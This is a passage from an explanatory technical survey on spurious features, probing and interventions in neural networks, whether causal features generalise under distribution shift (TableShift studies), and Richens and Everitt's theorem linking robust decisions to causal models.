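They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to predict the label from it. In a "linear" feature, positive examples have high values and negative examples have low ones, so one threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Their main experiments used synthetic datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones. Each feature alone was enough to predict the label perfectly.

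Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's values with values drawn at random from other examples. This keeps the feature's distribution but breaks its link with the label. They then measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they randomised the simple feature but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all the complex features, even in a dataset with 249 of them.

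When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy. Four standard image networks also used only the simple feature, the digit, to classify images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Yet one of these networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

The networks also relied on the simple feature in another dataset, even though it could predict the label only 95% of the time and each complex feature could predict it perfectly. They were right about 95% of the time on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in some other way, probably by memorising them.

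Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used semi-synthetic data, because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in ordinary data. Extreme simplicity bias may therefore be less common in practice than in these experiments.

### What decides between the two outcomes

Shah and colleagues measured which features affect a network's output, whereas refitting a head measures which features its encoder contains. Both results can therefore be true of the same network. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with similar images, called Dominoes. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows something harder to classify, which is either a digit from another pair, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The label always depends on the bottom half, and the top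 half matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

When the two halves agreed 95% or 99% of the time, a new head could recover the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone, even for cars and trucks. When the two halves always agreed, a new head still recovered the digits and clothes well but did poorly on cars and trucks.

The outcome therefore depends partly on how often the shortcut fails in training. If it never fails, a network that has learned the shortcut has almost no errors left to correct, so further training teaches it little else. Even a few exceptions keep producing errors that the harder feature would remove. The outcome also depends on how much harder the other feature is to learn and whether pretraining has already taught the network to recognise it.

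A few exceptions don't guarantee that a network will learn the complex features, as the synthetic dataset with the 95% feature shows. If memorising the exceptions is easier, the network can correct its training errors that way instead. Shah and colleagues did not try to decode the complex features from these networks, so the encoders may still have contained them. But they proved that, in a simplified case, training barely changes a small network's weights on the complex feature from their random starting values, so any information such an encoder contains about that feature was mostly there before training.

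### Why a new head helps

Last-layer retraining could improve worst-group accuracy even if the data for the new head were as unbalanced as the original training data, which seemed puzzling. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) report measurements that did not support their first hypothesis, which was that training had squeezed the examples of each class towards a single point dominated by the largest group, and that fresh data would undo this.

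They then varied the balance of the training data and the refitting data separately, from one minority example per 20 majority examples to equal numbers. To keep the comparison fair, they also gave the ordinary networks the data reserved for refitting. A new head gave significant gains only if its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it reduced performance if they were less balanced. Methods that seemed to work without group labels had usually improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong.

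So training in two stages has no special advantage. But the same experiment supports the idea that the encoder is not the main problem. A network with a new head did about as well as a network trained from the start on data with the same balance as the new head's training data. If imbalance had badly damaged the encoder, a new head should not have been enough to match that performance.

The head alone can also make a network rely on spurious features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear heads rely more on features that vary a lot. Fitting such a head usually involves a penalty on large weights. A feature with five times the spread of another needs only a fifth of the weight to change the score by the same amount, so its penalty is one twenty-fifth as large. If backgrounds vary more in the representation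 than birds do, the head will tend to use backgrounds.

Holstege and colleagues remove this preference by whitening the representation, which means centring and rescaling it so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. This requires no knowledge of the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with an ordinary head on the same representation. Whitening adds no information about the birds, so all of the improvement came from how the head used the information already in the representation.

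In a simulation where the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, an ordinary head relied on that feature for most examples and used random noise in the representation to fit the rest. The same kind of memorising probably explains the result with Shah and colleagues' 95% feature.

Whitening helps only if the spurious feature is the one that varies most. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words are not an especially simple feature and may be needed to judge some sentences correctly.

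Most of these results come from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are much smaller than today's large language models, and they do not always carry over to less artificial data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. It is still unknown how much of a large pretrained model's failure after a shift comes from its last layer.

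### Testing for presence and for use

Fitting a new head to a frozen encoder is an example of probing. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a feature from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for an input. If the probe predicts the feature accurately on new inputs, the activations contain the feature.

Testing whether the output uses the feature requires intervening on the network. The experimenter changes the activations that represent the feature, leaves the others alone, runs the rest of the network and records the output. For the original bar-image head, switching C from 0 to 1 in the representation raises the score by 1.79. If the head gave C a weight of zero, the same change would not affect the score, even though a probe could still read C perfectly from the representation.

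This kind of intervention identifies causes of the prediction, which may not be causes of Y. Switching S raises the original head's score by 2.60, more than switching C does, even though painting a vertical bar does not affect Y.

#### A case where they disagree

A network trained on the two-digit Dominoes images encoded a feature that its output did not use. The top digit is 0 or 1, the bottom digit is 7 or 9, and the label is the bottom digit. In the training images, each top digit always appeared with the same bottom digit. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the network on images in which all four combinations were equally common, which amounts to changing the top digit independently of the bottom one. Accuracy on the worst group was 0%, because the output followed the top digit. But a linear probe on the same network's activations identified the bottom digit with 99% accuracy, even in the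 worst group.

This experiment changed the images, not the activations. It still narrows down where the problem lies, because the probe received the same activations as the network's last layer. Information about the bottom digit reached that layer, but the layer gave it too little weight.

#### Objections to probes

As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on the top halves alone, so it had never seen a 7 or a 9, and applied the same kind of probe. The probe identified the bottom digit with 92.5% accuracy. Most of the original probe's success is therefore not evidence that training taught the network anything about 7s and 9s. Units that detect the strokes of a 0 or a 1 also respond to other digits, and the probe can learn to combine their responses.

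A probe's result also depends on how powerful the probe is. For the cars and trucks, a linear probe on a network trained only on the digits was 61.4% accurate, not far above chance. The activations may have contained more information in a form that a linear probe could not read. A more powerful probe might extract it, but such a probe could also learn much of the truck recognition itself instead of reading it from the activations. A linear probe is the right test of whether a new linear head would help, but its failure does not show that the information is absent.

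#### Objections to interventions

Changing a network's input or activations can put the network in a state it never reaches on real data. When Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the top half of the Dominoes images to remove the digit, they warned that the network might still be using that half. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the black half may look more like a 1. The output could then change because that half gives a misleading signal, although the experimenter meant it to give none.

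An intervention can also miss a feature that the output uses. Suppose the encoder keeps two copies of the horizontal bar, and the head outputs "yes" if either copy is present. Erasing either copy alone changes nothing, so only erasing both would show that the output depends on the bar.

The most basic difficulty is knowing which activations represent the feature. In the bar example, C and S each have their own number, but in a real network a feature is usually spread over many units. Researchers therefore look for a map from the activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always gives the same output as making the corresponding change in the network.

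Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is meaningless if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, such a map can match any neural network to any algorithm.

Suppose, for example, that a network outputs "yes" exactly when there is a vertical bar, whether or not there is also a horizontal one. We could get the same outputs from an algorithm that uses two other variables, whether there is a horizontal bar and whether there is exactly one bar, and outputs "yes" when one is true and the other is false. If we change the first variable in the network's activations and hold the second fixed, we must also change whether there is a vertical bar, so the output flips, as it would in the algorithm. The network therefore passes the test, and we might wrongly conclude that it uses the horizontal bar.

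Most interpretability research allows only linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent features linearly. A linear map can compute the number of bars, though not whether there is exactly one. If the horizontal bar is changed while that number is held fixed, the vertical bar must change too, so even linear maps can mislead when the variable held fixed is badly chosen.

The assumption of linearity is in dispute. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, but no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. This gives some support for using linear maps on language models, though researchers who search only with linear maps would be unlikely to find exceptions.

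Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy once maps need not be linear. Researchers can at least choose the permitted maps before the experiment and test them on a network that cannot have learned the algorithm. If the maps succeed on that network too, their success on the original network is weak evidence that the original uses the feature. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar check when they tried their probe on a network that had never seen a 7 or a 9.

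## Causal features under real-world shifts

The columns of a table have names such as "age" or "education", so people can often judge which ones influence the target, whereas no single pixel causes a photograph's label. Researchers can therefore use tables to test directly whether causes are safer inputs after a shift. They train one model on the causal columns and another on all columns, then compare their accuracy in a new environment.

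Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models restricted to causal features with models that used all available features on 16 prediction tasks. The models restricted to causal features were not more accurate in new domains on any of the tasks.

### How the features were sorted

All 16 tasks are yes-or-no predictions, and 14 come from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with naturally occurring shifts. Each task holds back a region or a group of people for testing. These are six of them:

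| What the model predicts | Trained on | Tested on | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Eight US Census divisions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People with a high-school diploma | People without one | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Diabetes | White people | People of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Three US regions | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
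| Death in hospital | Patients with other or no insurance | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| A pupil's next answer is correct | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. The larger "arguably causal" set adds features whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or runs in both directions. They called a feature anti-causal if the target almost certainly influences it and not the other way round. Some features fit none of these descriptions.

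For diabetes, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat and insulin can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

Because of this caution, the causal model of income uses age, gender, race and place of birth, but leaves out education and occupation, since income can influence those too. The theory behind invariance requires all the direct causes of the target, and the strict set is often far from complete. The arguably causal set is probably closer to complete, although it may include some features that are not causes.

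For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model, including neural networks, gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and causal methods such as IRM. They tried 50 settings for each kind and chose the best using only data from the training environments. They then measured accuracy in-domain, on new cases from the training environments, and out-of-domain, on the group they had held back.

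### All features did better

On all 16 tasks, models using all features had the highest accuracy in and out of domain, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features also matched or beat those using the strictly causal ones on every task.

The plotted out-of-domain accuracies span about 20 percentage points for income but only about one for diabetes and unemployment, even though the plots include a model that gives everyone the same answer. Few people are unemployed, so always answering "no" is right well over 90% of the time. On 7 of the 16 tasks, the strictly causal models essentially gave everyone the same answer, and such models hardly test whether a causal mechanism carries over to a new place. Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, and reached the same conclusion.

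Nastl and Hardt also measured whether causal models lose less accuracy after a shift, even if they start lower. Their measure, the shift gap, is out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy. Models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than strictly causal models on 7 tasks. Strictly causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The gaps for models with all features and models with arguably causal features were indistinguishable on 15 of 16 tasks. Non-causal features therefore didn't make models less stable, though they didn't make them clearly more stable.

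Most surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks that had them. Alone, the anti-causal features did no better in domain than a constant answer on these tasks, and on two they did extremely badly out of domain. One possible reason is that a weak symptom rarely changes a yes-or-no prediction by itself. High blood pressure may double the odds of diabetes and still leave "no" as the better prediction, but it can change the prediction to "yes" for someone whose other features already raise the odds.

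#### Causal methods and causal discovery

Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM and similar methods. None of these methods did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

Algorithms that try to discover causes from the data did not help either. The subset test of Peters and colleagues could run on six tasks. It found no invariant subset for four of them and no causes for a fifth. For the sixth, unemployment, it selected people's position in the household and whether they had worked in the previous week, but the second is a result of unemployment rather than a cause. Another algorithm, run on a sample of 1,000 people, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

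Large samples may partly explain the failure to find invariant subsets. The income data that Nastl and Hardt set aside for such analyses contain more than 120,000 people. With a sample that large, a statistical test can reject invariance because of differences too small to matter for prediction.

Invariance can still help identify causes, whether or not it improves accuracy. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) used the same causal labels on six TableShift datasets. With ten features, a method that required invariance identified more of the labelled causes than its ordinary counterpart on four datasets, and the same number on a fifth.

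### Could the sorting be wrong?

Nastl and Hardt accept that they probably misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check how much those errors mattered. They removed the causal features one at a time, and added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features on each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these feature sets beat the full set. For income, 500 subsets are only a tiny fraction of the roughly 8 million possible, so a better one may exist, but using it would require a way to find it.

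The exception was the task about pupils' answers, which uses data from an online learning tool. Some feature subsets did better out of domain than the full set, and all of these subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not support causal models. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools, which may explain the result, but Nastl and Hardt leave it as an open question.

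They also removed non-causal features one at a time. Out-of-domain accuracy fell significantly when they removed marital status or survey year from the income task, state of residence from the high blood pressure task, or hospital from the sepsis task. These features may contain information about unrecorded circumstances, such as the local economy or the kind of patients a hospital treats.

### Had the causal features themselves shifted?

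Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the benchmark did not meet the conditions under which causal features should perform better. They looked at three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and all-feature models: income, public health insurance and voting. In their appendix, Nastl and Hardt estimate how much each feature's relationship with the target differs between the training and test data. Several causal features, including race and place of birth for income, had some of the largest shifts, while many non-causal features had hardly shifted.

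Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders. A third possibility is that the relationship between one cause and the target changed because another cause became more common, which can happen even if the data include that other cause. In the bar images, for example, a horizontal bar predicts Y=1 more strongly when the coin H1 lands heads more often, and this would be true even if the data included the coin. A shift measured for one feature at a time therefore does not show that the mechanism changed.

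Even correctly chosen causal features can be at a disadvantage when the training data lacks values that are common in the test data. For public health insurance, the models were trained on people without a disability and tested on people with one. The causal features include difficulty seeing and difficulty remembering, and a model cannot learn how these affect coverage if nobody in the training data has them. Likewise, Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 or over, so a model of hospital deaths has to apply what it learned about age to patients who are mostly older than those it was trained on.

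A cause may also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. They point out that social scientists generally don't expect causal relationships to be universal.

Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict causal theory but suggest that real tabular datasets rarely satisfy its assumptions. Machlanski and colleagues largely agree, but say Nastl and Hardt should have checked whether each feature was stable before including it. This check requires labelled data from the new environment, whereas people hoped to use causal knowledge to decide which features to trust before they had such data.

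#### When the other features reverse

Machlanski and colleagues also show a case in which the causal model wins. They generated data from

y = ax + s bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and a and b are fixed. The number s is 1 in training. In one test it stays at 1, and the model with all features predicts better. In the other it changes to −1, and the model that uses only x predicts better.

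A version with one feature in r shows how large the shift has to be. Let a and b be 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. The average squared errors are:

| s in the new environment | Causal feature only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

The model with all features outperforms the causal model until the relationship has lost half its strength. The causal model is therefore not the better choice under a modest shift, even though the other feature is unstable.

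The experiment shows less about causes than its description suggests. If the equation describes how y arises, changing r changes y, so r is a cause whose effect reverses. The model without r performs better because r has become misleading, and it would perform better for the same reason if x were only correlated with y and r were a cause.

Nastl and Hardt ran simulations with causal, anti-causal and spurious features, shifting one part of the system at a time by up to ten standard deviations of the noise. Using all features worked best except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features, where using the causal features alone worked better.

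### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues have a different explanation for why models that use all features do better. They argue that such tabular datasets usually have hidden confounders, and that these differ between environments, so the observed causes are not enough for a stable prediction.

#### A relationship with the wrong sign

In one simulation, Y increases with X within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. IRM and two other methods designed for distribution shift produce a similar error.

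An invented medical example shows how this happens. Suppose patients recover according to

recovery score = 100 + dose − 2 × severity

Three hospitals treat patients with severities of 10, 20 and 30. Doctors match the average dose to the severity but vary it a little from patient to patient. The average scores are then 90, 80 and 70. Within each hospital, one more unit of the drug raises the score by 1. If the severity is missing from the table, the pooled data fit a line close to

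recovery score = 100 − dose

A fourth hospital opens with a severity of 40. For a patient there who receives a dose of 45, the line predicts a score of 55, but the true value is 65.

Reddy and colleagues found that a model recovered the right direction if it also received summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their average and spread. In the hospital example, the average dose equals the severity, so the model can learn

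recovery score = 100 + dose − 2 × average dose in the hospital

This gives the correct prediction, 65, at the fourth hospital. It requires data on a batch of patients from that hospital, but not their outcomes, and it works only while the average dose reflects severity. If a hospital gave high doses because the drug was cheap there, the prediction would be wrong again.

#### The decomposition of predictive information

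To generalise from such examples, Reddy and colleagues break down the information that a model's prediction Ŷ contains about Y. Let E be the environment and Z the representation. Then

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Z;Y | E) − ½ I(Z;E | Y) + ½ I(Y;E) + ½ I(Z;E) − ½ I(Y;E | Z) − I(Z;Y | Ŷ)

This formula is exact because it follows from the definition of mutual information. The difference between I(Z;Y) and I(Z;Y | E) equals both I(Z;E) − I(Z;E | Y) and I(Y;E) − I(Y;E | Z), and the formula averages these two expressions. The last term is the information in Z that the head does not pass on.

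As a numerical example with the bar images, suppose two laboratories record equal numbers of natural images, and the coin H1 lands heads 10% of the time in one laboratory and 90% in the other. The encoder keeps both bars, and the prediction head outputs the correct probability.

| Name of the term | Quantity | Weight | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional informativeness | I(Z;Y given E) | +1 | 0.161 |
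| Variation | I(Z;E given Y) | −½ | 0.412 |
| Label shift | I(Y;E) | +½ | 0.119 |
| Feature shift | I(Z;E) | +½ | 0.531 |
| Concept shift | I(Y;E given Z) | −½ | 0 |
| Residual | I(Z;Y given Ŷ) | −1 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 0.280 bits, which is all the information the images contain about Y.

Reddy and colleagues then claim that if a hidden confounder shifts and the features are either all causes of Y or all effects of Y, the four middle terms would cancel, leaving only conditional informativeness and the residual. They conclude that a model should learn the relationships specific to each environment instead of looking for a single invariant one. It could do this, for example, by combining sub-models that each handle one value of the confounder.

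The bar images satisfy these conditions, since the image affects Y and the hidden coin affects both, but the middle terms add up to 0.119 bits, not zero. The argument for cancellation assumes that variation is at least as large as feature shift, because holding Y fixed opens an extra path of dependence between the representation and the environment. But an extra path can also weaken the total dependence, and here it falls from 0.531 to 0.412 bits. The cancellation therefore does not hold in general, at least as the 2025 preprint states it.

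High predictive information also does not guarantee accurate predictions. If a model's yes-or-no answers were all wrong in a new environment, they would contain as much information about Y there as if they were all right. The advice to learn environment-specific relationships makes sense in the hospital example, but the decomposition does not justify it for shifts in general.

#### Why a proxy helps

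The argument about proxies is more convincing. Suppose a blood marker measures severity accurately but has no effect on recovery. A purely causal model would leave it out. A model that includes it can predict

recovery score = 100 + dose − 2 × marker

and this works in every hospital, including the fourth. A non-causal feature can thus make a prediction more stable by standing in for a cause that is missing from the table. Marital status, the survey year and the state of residence may play this part in Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

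Reddy and colleagues state that adding such features raises conditional informativeness and lowers concept shift, but increases variation. In their simulations, where the proxies depended only on the confounder, adding more proxies reduced prediction error. A bad proxy can increase concept shift. For example, if two hospitals reported the marker on opposite scales, the same reading would mean mild illness in one and severe illness in the other.

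#### Results on real tables

Reddy and colleagues also tested five methods on eight of the TableShift tasks, using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. These are the average out-of-domain accuracies:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Group DRO (minimises the loss in the worst group) | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
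| IRM | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| VREx (penalises differences in loss between environments) | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

For XGBoost, using the arguably causal features instead of only the causal ones adds 6.8 percentage points, and including all the other features adds only another 0.28. Three of the five methods do slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones. On these averages, most of the drop in performance comes from leaving out plausible causes, and there is little evidence that clearly non-causal features help. The results are averaged over five random choices of training settings, so poor settings may explain part of the low scores for IRM and VREx.

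The evidence that hidden confounding is responsible is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated several kinds of shift on the eight tasks and took their presence as a sign of hidden confounding. But other changes can produce the same shifts. For example, a state that changes its eligibility rules for food stamps alters P(Y | X) directly, without any confounder.

Some of the estimates are also impossible. A yes-or-no target has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so the environment cannot provide more than 1 bit about it. The preprint estimates the concept shift, I(Y;E | X), at between 1.88 and 2.13 on seven of the eight tasks. Calculating it from the other three quantities in the same table gives values between 0.02 and 0.42.

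*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up by the same group (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues), attributes part of the success of boosted trees to an ability to infer stable environments when hidden confounders shift. This could explain XGBoost's lead over the neural network in the table, but boosted trees also led in domain, so they may simply be better at learning from tabular data.

### What the benchmarks can show

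Across the 15 combinations of method and features in that study, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy have a correlation of about 0.94. The title of *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, a paper cited in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026), states an exception to this pattern.

When the two accuracies rise together, a benchmark is a poor test of whether a model has avoided spurious features. If relying on a spurious feature raises accuracy on both distributions, the feature still predicts the target after the shift, and a model that ignores it loses accuracy. Machlanski and colleagues cite 2024 work by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo on a condition called spurious correlation reversal. A model prepared for such a reversal gains no advantage on a benchmark that never comes close to one.

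Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for this pattern in many tabular datasets. If environments differ only in how often each kind of person occurs, P(Y | X) is the same in all of them, and so is the best prediction for each person. It then makes sense to use every available feature to approximate that prediction as closely as possible. They place the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods, who they say should provide real datasets on which those methods succeed.

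In 2008, a new information system at one hospital changed how staff recorded measurements, and models trained on the raw data became much less accurate. Models remained surprisingly accurate when they used clinical concepts defined by experts, which group different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Expert knowledge helped under this natural shift, but it was knowledge of what the measurements meant, not necessarily of what caused the outcome.

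#### Average and worst cases

The theory that favours causal features is about the worst case. Let 𝒬 be the set of all distributions that interventions on the features can produce. If the table includes every direct cause of Y and the mechanism behind Y stays fixed, the causal predictor is the one that minimises

max over Q in 𝒬 of the expected loss under Q

The interventions can be arbitrarily large, so this protects against shifts that may never happen. Nastl and Hardt note that another predictor can have a much smaller error under milder shifts.

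In the earlier table of errors, suppose that s is 1 in most new environments and −1 in the rest. The causal model's error is always 2. The other model's error is 1 when s is 1 and 5 when s is −1, so its average error is lower if s is −1 in fewer than a quarter of the environments. A company that forecasts demand in hundreds of towns might reasonably prefer the lower average. A hospital that cannot tolerate an error of 5 might choose the causal model even if reversals are rare.

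Each of the 16 tasks has one held-out group, chosen because the data were available. Together, the tasks give a rough idea of how well models perform under typical shifts, at least in American social and medical data, but very little information about the worst case.

#### Natural shifts and deliberate interventions

A spurious feature can also stay useful under a natural shift when it would not under an intervention. For example, two models of the bar images might be trained in a laboratory where the coin H1 is fair. One uses both bars, so its answers follow the vertical bar. The other uses only the horizontal bar.

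| Test | Accuracy with both bars | Accuracy with the horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory | 75% | 65% |
| Laboratory where H1=1 in 80% of cases | 75% | 65% |
| Vertical bars stamped on at random | 50% | 65% |

The model with both bars would perform best however many laboratories we compared, if they differed only in how the coin landed, but those comparisons would not show what happens when someone starts stamping.

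Nastl and Hardt warn against applying their findings to causal inference in general, and describe a medical case that shows why. In the 1990s, researchers used data from 78 hospitals in 23 American states to build a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than the general population, because hospitals had a policy of admitting them to intensive care, where they received aggressive treatment.

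Since the policy was common across hospitals, asthma would probably predict survival in a held-out hospital too, and a model that ignored it would score worse. But if doctors used the prediction to send patients with asthma home, those patients would lose the treatment that had made them appear low-risk.

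## Agents that act under interventions

A doctor who knew that intensive care was protecting the asthma patients would not have sent them home, whatever the pneumonia model predicted. This suggests that a system needs some causal knowledge to keep making good decisions when conditions change. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this claim. If an agent makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts, an observer can infer an approximate causal model of the agent's environment from those decisions.

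### The theorem and its assumptions

In Richens and Everitt's setup, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision D and receives a utility U, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into decisions. The regret of a policy is the expected utility the agent loses by not following the best policy. Prediction is a special case where the decision is a label and the utility is the negative of the loss.

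The shifts are interventions that remap a variable's values by a fixed rule, which cannot depend on any other variable. For example, an intervention can set a variable to a constant or swap "yes" and "no". A mixture applies different interventions to different shares of the cases.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, the optimal policies under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences the utility. Policies with a regret of at most δ determine an approximate model. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones. Conversely, someone with a causal model that includes all common causes can compute an optimal policy for any of these shifts, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

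The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. A diagnosis does not change which disease a patient has, but steering changes a car's position, so driving falls outside the theorem. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and Ceriscioli and Mohan state in the title of a 2025 paper that it holds "even under mediation".

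The best policy must also depend on the distribution of the environment, because if one decision were always best, the agent would not need to know anything about its environment. The observer has to know the utility function and which variables exist. These variables must include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.

"Almost all" excludes coincidences, as in the coarsening theorem. For example, a disease might make pain more variable without changing its average. If a doctor's utility depends only on average pain, her best decision is the same whether or not patients have the disease, so an observer could not learn about this effect from her decisions.

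### Finding the point where the decision switches

The proof gradually changes a mixture of interventions until the agent's decision switches. Suppose a doctor decides whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have disease X, disease Y, or both. She cannot observe either disease. Giving the painkiller scores +6 for a patient with disease Y and −4 for anyone else, because of side effects. An observer knows these scores and wants to find out whether X causes Y.

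The observer first tells the doctor that all patients have been cured of X. If p is the probability that such a patient has Y, the expected benefit of the painkiller is

6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

The doctor withholds the painkiller, so the observer learns only that p is below 0.4. Next, the observer describes populations in which a share q of the patients have been cured of X and the rest have been given Y. At q = 0 everyone has Y and the doctor gives the painkiller, while at q = 1 she withholds it. Somewhere in between she must be indifferent. If she switches at q = 0.75, then

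0.75 × (10p − 4) + 0.25 × 6 = 0

This gives p = 0.2. The observer then repeats the procedure with patients who have all been given X. If the result is 0.7, giving someone X raises the probability of Y from 0.2 to 0.7, so X causes Y. In the general proof, the observer starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards through their causes.

A doctor who tolerates some regret may switch too early or too late. If she accepts a loss of up to 0.4 points, she might switch anywhere between q = 0.70 and q = 0.80, and the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 0.14 to 0.25. The observer can still detect a rise in p to 0.7 but could miss a rise to 0.22, which is why the approximate graph may lack weak arrows.

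Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. One variable influenced the other, and the procedure had to identify the direction of influence. The simulated agent chose at random between the two options whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. The procedure still found the right direction in about 90% of environments when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before the shift. Guessing would be right in 50%.

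The result shows that the procedure still works when agents are imperfect. It is not evidence that trained networks contain causal models, because the simulation computed the correct decision from the true environment and then added errors.

### Where the causal information comes from

The doctor in the example knew exactly which shift had occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the theorem stronger, because adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one. The harder task must require at least as much knowledge as the easier one.

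That argument applies to an agent that adapts without further training, which is the case Richens and Everitt focus on. But the theorem covers any collection of good policies, however they were found. In an example in their appendix, a doctor might find the right policy for each shifted population by trying treatments at random and observing the results. She could start with no causal knowledge, and an observer could still recover the causal graph from her final policies, because her experiments on each new population would have provided the information.

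Ceriscioli and Mohan describe how an agent could plan when it has a causal model but does not know which shift has occurred. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the state of the world and the possible shifts, and updates it after each observation. Suppose a delivery rover considers dry and icy ground equally likely, and its wheels slip on 10% of moves on dry ground and 50% on ice. After one slip, the probability of ice rises to 83%. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that adding unknown shifts preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning algorithms rely on. The agent still needs a causal model and a list of possible shifts in advance.

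#### How many shifts are enough?

The theorem requires the agent to make good decisions under every mixture of interventions on every environment variable. A yes-or-no variable has four possible remappings: leave it alone, swap its values, set it to yes, or set it to no. Ten such variables therefore have more than a million combinations of remappings, and infinitely many mixtures of those combinations.

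No benchmark comes close to this. Each tabular task had one held-out group, and good performance under one shift may require no causal knowledge. For example, the four causal models of the bar images lead to the same predictions however often the hidden coin lands heads, so good performance when that frequency changes does not distinguish between them.

They do lead to different predictions if someone stamps vertical bars on the images at random. An agent that knows about the stamping should ignore the vertical bar if the hidden coin affects Y, and keep using it if the bar itself affects Y. The agent cannot tell from the natural images which response is right. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden in the task of adapting to new environments.

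They expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, though less than a full causal model. They have not proved how much causal knowledge an agent needs to be robust to a realistic set of shifts.

#### Recoverable from behaviour

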